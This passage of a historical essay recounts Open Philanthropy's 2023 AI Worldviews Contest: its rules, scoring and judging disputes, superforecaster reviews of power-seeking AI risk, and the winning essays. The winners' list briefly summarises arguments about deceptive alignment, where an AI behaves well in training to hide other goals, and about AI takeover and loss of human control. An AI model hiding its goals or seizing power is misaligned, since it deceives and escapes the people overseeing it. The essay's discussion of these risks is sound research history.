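Ten days after Colbourn's request, Open Philanthropy said it would run its own contest in early 2023. Schukraft (2022) wrote in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy had been pleased to see the Future Fund invite challenges to its assumptions, and that the Prize was now probably "no longer moving forward". Many people had already put serious time and thought into their entries. Open Philanthropy did not want that effort to go to waste, and it wanted to encourage more such work. It announced the contest before settling the details because it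 wanted to relieve some of the uncertainty and capture some of the value the Prize had created before that value was lost.

Schukraft stressed that this was "a new contest, not a continuation". He said it would differ substantially, with less prize money overall, different judges, and changes to how the rules defined a winning entry. The purpose would stay the same, and he expected people could easily adapt what they had written for the Prize.

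By starting a new contest, Open Philanthropy avoided taking on any of the Future Fund's promises. This partly answers Geuss's objection, since Open Philanthropy was not picking out one group to whom the fund had made commitments and paying them in full. It also left entrants with little to plan around. Jordan Arel asked the next day whether the new contest would use similar probability thresholds, because researchers were deciding whether to continue with particular lines of work. Schukraft had already said that he could not yet answer many concrete questions, including about deadlines and prize amounts.

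The most urgent problem was eligibility. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out within about an hour that if existing posts might not count, people would hold back their work until the formal announcement. Others asked whether the contest would accept anything published since the Prize opened. On 8 December Schukraft confirmed that work posted after 23 September 2022 would be eligible and said there was no need to delay. The Prize had accepted only work published after its own announcement on that date, so in practice the new rule let Prize entrants submit the same essays to the contest. The confirmation came seventeen days after the pre-announcement, and until then authors with a finished draft had good reason to wait.

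In February another reader asked about essays already submitted elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's lawyer replied that these could enter as long as the author could still license them to Open Philanthropy. The Prize's terms should not have prevented this, since they gave the Future Fund only a non-exclusive licence, and only to winning entries.

Most readers welcomed the news, and Peter Wildeford was glad that the December deadline had apparently been dropped. A reader called c.trout wanted several judges from outside effective altruism, which he feared was becoming an echo chamber. Michael Cohen suggested anonymous reviews, with a chance for authors to reply before the judges decided. Noah Scales asked Open Philanthropy to guarantee that it would award the prize money, and to read every entry that met a published minimum standard. Dan Oblinger thought that insisting on unpublished work had discouraged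 part-time researchers, who needed time and feedback to develop an idea. He proposed excluding only work that had already won a prize.

Stein-Perlman was not sure that such contests were a good idea. He doubted that they added much good work compared with what the entrants would have done otherwise, or that they steered researchers or money to the right places. Porby offered his own week of extra work as a counterexample, but he had also noticed a drawback. When another prize came along, he could have made his entry look more original by withholding information until he submitted it, though he published the information anyway.

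## Open Philanthropy's contest of 2023: its terms and what it rescued

Open Philanthropy accepted entries for the Contest from 9 March to 31 May 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) kept two of the Prize's three questions: the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043, and the probability of existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. It dropped the question about 2100 and asked that each essay address only one question. It offered six awards, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, for a total of $225,000. Schukraft and Favaloro hoped that even these much smaller sums would encourage people who had started work for the Prize to share it. Schukraft had already confirmed that anything first published since the Prize opened on 23 September 2022 would be eligible.

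The Future Fund had guaranteed only $195,000 in prizes, though its largest advertised prizes far exceeded Open Philanthropy's pool. Entrants who had never expected to win $1.5 million lost little from the change.

| | The Prize | The Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | AGI by 2043; AGI by 2100; catastrophe given AGI by 2070 | AGI by 2043; catastrophe given AGI by 2070 |
| Meaning of AGI | AI that transforms the world as much as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less | AI that people can quickly and cheaply train for nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less |
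| Money | Up to $1.5 million for one entry; $195,000 guaranteed in all | $225,000 in six fixed awards |
| Deadline | 23 December 2022 | 31 May 2023 |
| Judges | Future Fund staff, with superforecasters as a check | Anonymous Open Philanthropy employees and contractors |
| Entries read | Mainly those that attracted attention | All |
| Test for winning | Moving Beckstead's estimate to a threshold, for the largest awards | Changing the judges' beliefs (67%) and clarifying concepts (33%) |

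Open Philanthropy applied its definitions loosely and welcomed essays about related ideas such as transformative AI, because its real interest was the danger from advanced AI. When a reader asked whether a future that was merely much worse than it could have been would count as a catastrophe, Schukraft called the point debatable and said entrants could stick to more recognisable disasters, such as extinction or a collapse without recovery. Beckstead had simply answered yes to a similar question.

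### From thresholds to marks

Open Philanthropy replaced the prize thresholds with a looser test of how much an essay informed a panel of its staff. An essay could do this by changing a panelist's central estimate, by clarifying a concept or crux so that the panelist could see what research to do next, or by changing the shape of a panelist's probability distribution. For example, two people may both give AGI a 20% chance by 2043, but if one puts nearly all of that chance before 2030, she has more reason to pay for work that will be useful soon.

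Open Philanthropy kept the judges anonymous so that nobody could write for one judge's beliefs, but it disclosed the range of their views. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Their probabilities of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, or from 0.053 to 1 in odds, a factor of 19. The Future Fund had offered $1.5 million for raising Beckstead's odds of catastrophe by a factor of 17. Prize thresholds would have made little sense for this panel, because almost any figure Open Philanthropy chose would have been close to some judge's existing opinion.

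Anonymity also meant that entrants to the Contest could not ask the judges about their cruxes. Habryka had struggled to write for the Prize because he did not know Beckstead's cruxes, but he could at least ask Beckstead. Contest entrants had only Open Philanthropy's published work on AI, which the organization said broadly represented the panel's views.

Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) set out three rounds of judging. In the first, one or two judges would read every essay without knowing who wrote it and remove any that was not a good-faith entry. To pass, an essay had to be at least 500 words long, answer the question, engage critically with the academic literature and not be generated by AI software. Up to four judges would then choose at least 24 finalists, and up to eight would pick the winners. Reading every entry was a clear improvement on the Future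 Fund's plan to wait for readers to find the good ones. But the rules guaranteed blind grading only in the first round, where it mattered least.

In the later rounds, judges gave each essay a mark from 0 to 10 for changing their beliefs and another for clarifying concepts, with weights of 67% and 33%. An essay with marks of 9 and 4 would narrowly beat one with marks of 6 and 10:

0.67 × 9 + 0.33 × 4 = 7.35

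0.67 × 6 + 0.33 × 10 = 7.32

A point for changing beliefs therefore counted about twice as much as a point for clarity, and an essay that changed nobody's beliefs could score at most 3.3. This scoring partly resolved Sempere's complaint about the Prize, since an essay now earned credit for moving the judges halfway to some figure.

The contest invited criticism, but its rules barred entries from containing anything that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill" of Open Philanthropy or its staff. This looks like standard legal wording, in a list that also bans obscenity and threats. Still, Open Philanthropy could disqualify entries at its sole discretion, and an essayist who argued that its AI grants had done harm might have wondered whether the rule applied.

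### The argument over the judges

David Thorstad, the philosopher who had asked the Future Fund to add a less worried judge, objected that all the judges came from Open Philanthropy. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more generally, tended to have "strong and niche views" about AI. He thought the Contest would be more credible if the judges better represented the field.

Schukraft replied that he also worried about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and he feared that judges might miss an excellent point from an outsider because its style of argument was unfamiliar. Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted the essays to change its own thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent.

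Other readers disagreed about whether to broaden the judging panel. One argued that if the panel included a social conservative, an essay might win with arguments that appealed to her but not to Open Philanthropy, which would have paid for an essay that taught it nothing. This reader thought Open Philanthropy should look for variety among its staff and entrants instead. Supporters of a broader panel pointed to research on group deliberation, which suggests that like-minded, self-selecting groups that talk mostly online are prone to groupthink and extremism. They added that an in-house panel is good at identifying arguments that Open Philanthropy finds compelling, which are not necessarily the ones that are compelling.

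When somebody asked what a better procedure would look like, the answer was that a foundation offering a prize to advance scientific understanding would usually put no more than one or two of its own people on the judging panel and fill the rest mostly with leading researchers. It would allow at least six months for original research and, unlike Open Philanthropy, would not discourage entries of more than 5,000 words.

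Schukraft's reasoning is sound for a contest meant to inform one funder. It is less helpful if the judges share a mistaken assumption that keeps them from recognizing a good essay. The Future Fund had tried to guard against this with a panel of superforecasters, but the Contest had no equivalent.

### Outside tests of the same beliefs

Open Philanthropy paid for outside opinions separately from the Contest. One of these projects, like the Contest, came from the Future Fund. According to Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the fund initiated a review by Good Judgment's superforecasters of his 2021 report, and Open Philanthropy, his employer, took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy values the contract at $231,000, slightly more than the Contest's six awards combined.

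The superforecasters assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's six steps. They first worked alone, then used a shared platform to question one another's views, and updated their forecasts in May 2023.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith in 2021 | Superforecasters in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building sufficiently capable AI becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
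| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power at large scale | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, but they were far more confident that people would contain the damage. They forecast the overall risk of 1% separately, and multiplying their six medians gives only about 0.2%. They also answered a question close to the one in both competitions, putting the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, given AGI by 2070. If Beckstead had adopted that figure because of an essay, its author would have won $500,000, since 6% is below the 7% threshold.

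Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards them. The arguments in the reviews had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters about distant events, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that the superforecasters' lower numbers had to make him less confident, since higher ones would have made him more so.

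In his reply to Thorstad, Schukraft mentioned another project, an adversarial collaboration with people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about AI risk. The two sides would try to agree on the cruxes of their dispute, so that Open Philanthropy would better understand how new developments should change its probabilities. He hoped to share more about it that summer.

Open Philanthropy gave its highest praise to work from outside the Contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) announced a separate $75,000 award, larger than any essayist's prize, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's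 later research.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters predicted various global risks and could earn money by persuading one another. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Few people changed their minds despite months of paid argument, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change minds by paying for arguments. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

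### The winners and the work begun for the Prize

The Contest attracted 135 submissions. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) dates the awards to August, and Schukraft announced them on 30 September.

Only one winning essay directly addressed when AGI would arrive. In *AGI and the EMH*, Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023) argued that if investors expected AI to bring enormous wealth or extinction within thirty years, they would want to save less, and interest rates would be high. Long-term rates after inflation were low, so they concluded that either AGI was further away than many forecasters thought or the markets were badly wrong.

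The other five were about risk:

- Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the sudden rise in human abilities was no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.
- Wheaton (2023), in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, thought it very unlikely that an AI would behave well in training merely to hide other goals.
- Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, started from comparable cases, such as the species that died out after humans arrived, and got average estimates of roughly 0.03% to 4% for AI-caused extinction by 2070.
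- Michael Cohen, who had suggested a rebuttal stage for the Contest, argued that AI trained to imitate people would probably not wipe them out.
- Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argued that uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe makes a low-risk world more likely than people suppose.

| Winner | Award | First published | Known connection to the Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halperin and colleagues | $50,000 | 10 January 2023 | Used the Future Fund's estimates |
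| Pope | $50,000 | 11 April 2023 | None |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | 21 February 2023 | None |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | About 22 May 2023 | None |
| Cohen | $25,000 | By 31 May 2023 | None |
| Bates | $25,000 | 18 October 2022 | Written as an entry |

Bates's essay is the clear example of a rescued entry. He posted it on the EA Forum three weeks before the Future Fund's staff resigned, and the copy on Open Philanthropy's website is still introduced as an entry in the fund's contest.

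Bates surveyed 42 people about a version of Carlsmith's steps. Multiplying their average answers gave a risk of 18.7%, not far from Beckstead's 15%. He then combined different people's answers into many synthetic forecasts. The catastrophe requires every step to happen, so a single low answer makes the product low, and more than half of the forecasts came out below 3%. He preferred to summarize them with the geometric mean of the odds, which is the nth root of the product of n odds. This gave 1.6%, compared with 9.65% for the ordinary average.

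For the Prize, the choice of average could have been worth $1.5 million. Moving the fund's estimate to 1.6% would have passed the 3% threshold, while moving it to 9.65% would not have reached even the 7% threshold. In the EA Forum discussion of the essay, a reader called Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the judging, argued for the ordinary average because the fund had defined its probabilities as betting odds. If a bet is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, someone offered it should treat the chance as 25%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Ross did not expect the essay to win an award for changing the fund's estimates.

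Ross seems right about the bet. Bates replied that the distribution was the point of his essay, and that a funder should spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. This argument helped him little under the Prize's thresholds, but the Contest explicitly rewarded changing the shape of a distribution. The forecaster Jaime Sevilla later identified a more serious weakness, which was that Bates had mixed different people's answers and so assumed that their opinions on one step were independent of their opinions on the next.

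The other connections are looser. Halperin and colleagues used the Future Fund's 15% in their model and tested the fund's figures for AGI by 2043. In the model, a 20% chance of AGI by then raised the thirty-year interest rate by 1.1 percentage points, and a 45% chance raised it by about three. They thanked Aschenbrenner, formerly of the fund, for his help but did not call the essay a Prize entry. Wheaton wrote that he had merged and revised earlier posts to enter the Contest. He published the result in February, before Open Philanthropy had announced its full terms, so the pre-announcement evidently encouraged at least one person to keep working.

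Bates's $25,000 was 11% of the prize money, but the Contest may have rescued more work than that share suggests. The EA Forum's pages for the Prize and the Contest (*Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023) both list an essay by Kiel Brennan-Marquez on how a misaligned AI might coexist with people. He published it on 10 December 2022, a month after the fund's staff had left, and it did not win. These pages are incomplete, since Bates's winning essay is missing from the Contest's. There is no public count of how many of the 135 submissions began as work for the Prize.

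### Complaints about the result

Chris Leong, a reader, took the choice of winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, and asked by how much. Schukraft answered that its staff had no single view and that the essays had not collectively moved the judges "a ton". Open Philanthropy had been looking for the best challenges to its worldview, so he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges.

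This is a fair but incomplete explanation of the pattern. A judge who gave AGI by 2043 a 10% chance could also have been wrong in the other direction, and several people had submitted essays arguing that the danger was greater or closer. The reply also shows how much the test had changed. Two-thirds of the marks were for changing beliefs, but the six highest-scoring essays would win even if they changed them only slightly. Shay Ben Moshe asked whether any submission had changed a panelist's mind in one of the ways Open Philanthropy had listed, and if so how, but got no answer in the thread.

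Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, was surprised that five of the six winning essays were about risk. He had expected three for each question, although he conceded that the rules did not promise this. If the judges cared more about risk, he would have liked to know before he wrote about timelines.

The essay on interest rates drew the most criticism. Daniel Eth thought it was already obvious that markets did not expect AGI soon. Matthew Barnett saw value in testing an obvious belief against precise predictions, but said the essay had persuaded him less than informal evidence had. Sanders defended the essay, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake have good reason to be right, so their opinion is some evidence, though not proof.

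Zach Stein-Perlman worried that readers would defer to the winning essays because of Open Philanthropy's standing. Schukraft had tried to prevent this by saying that the judges did not endorse every argument and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. But he did not say which arguments the judges had found persuasive, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that without this information almost nobody would know what to do with the essays. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the one on interest rates. He set up prediction markets on whether reviewing each winner would be a good use of his time, and based on the results he read Pope's essay and wrote a response. He did not plan to review the other four unless that response got unexpectedly good feedback.
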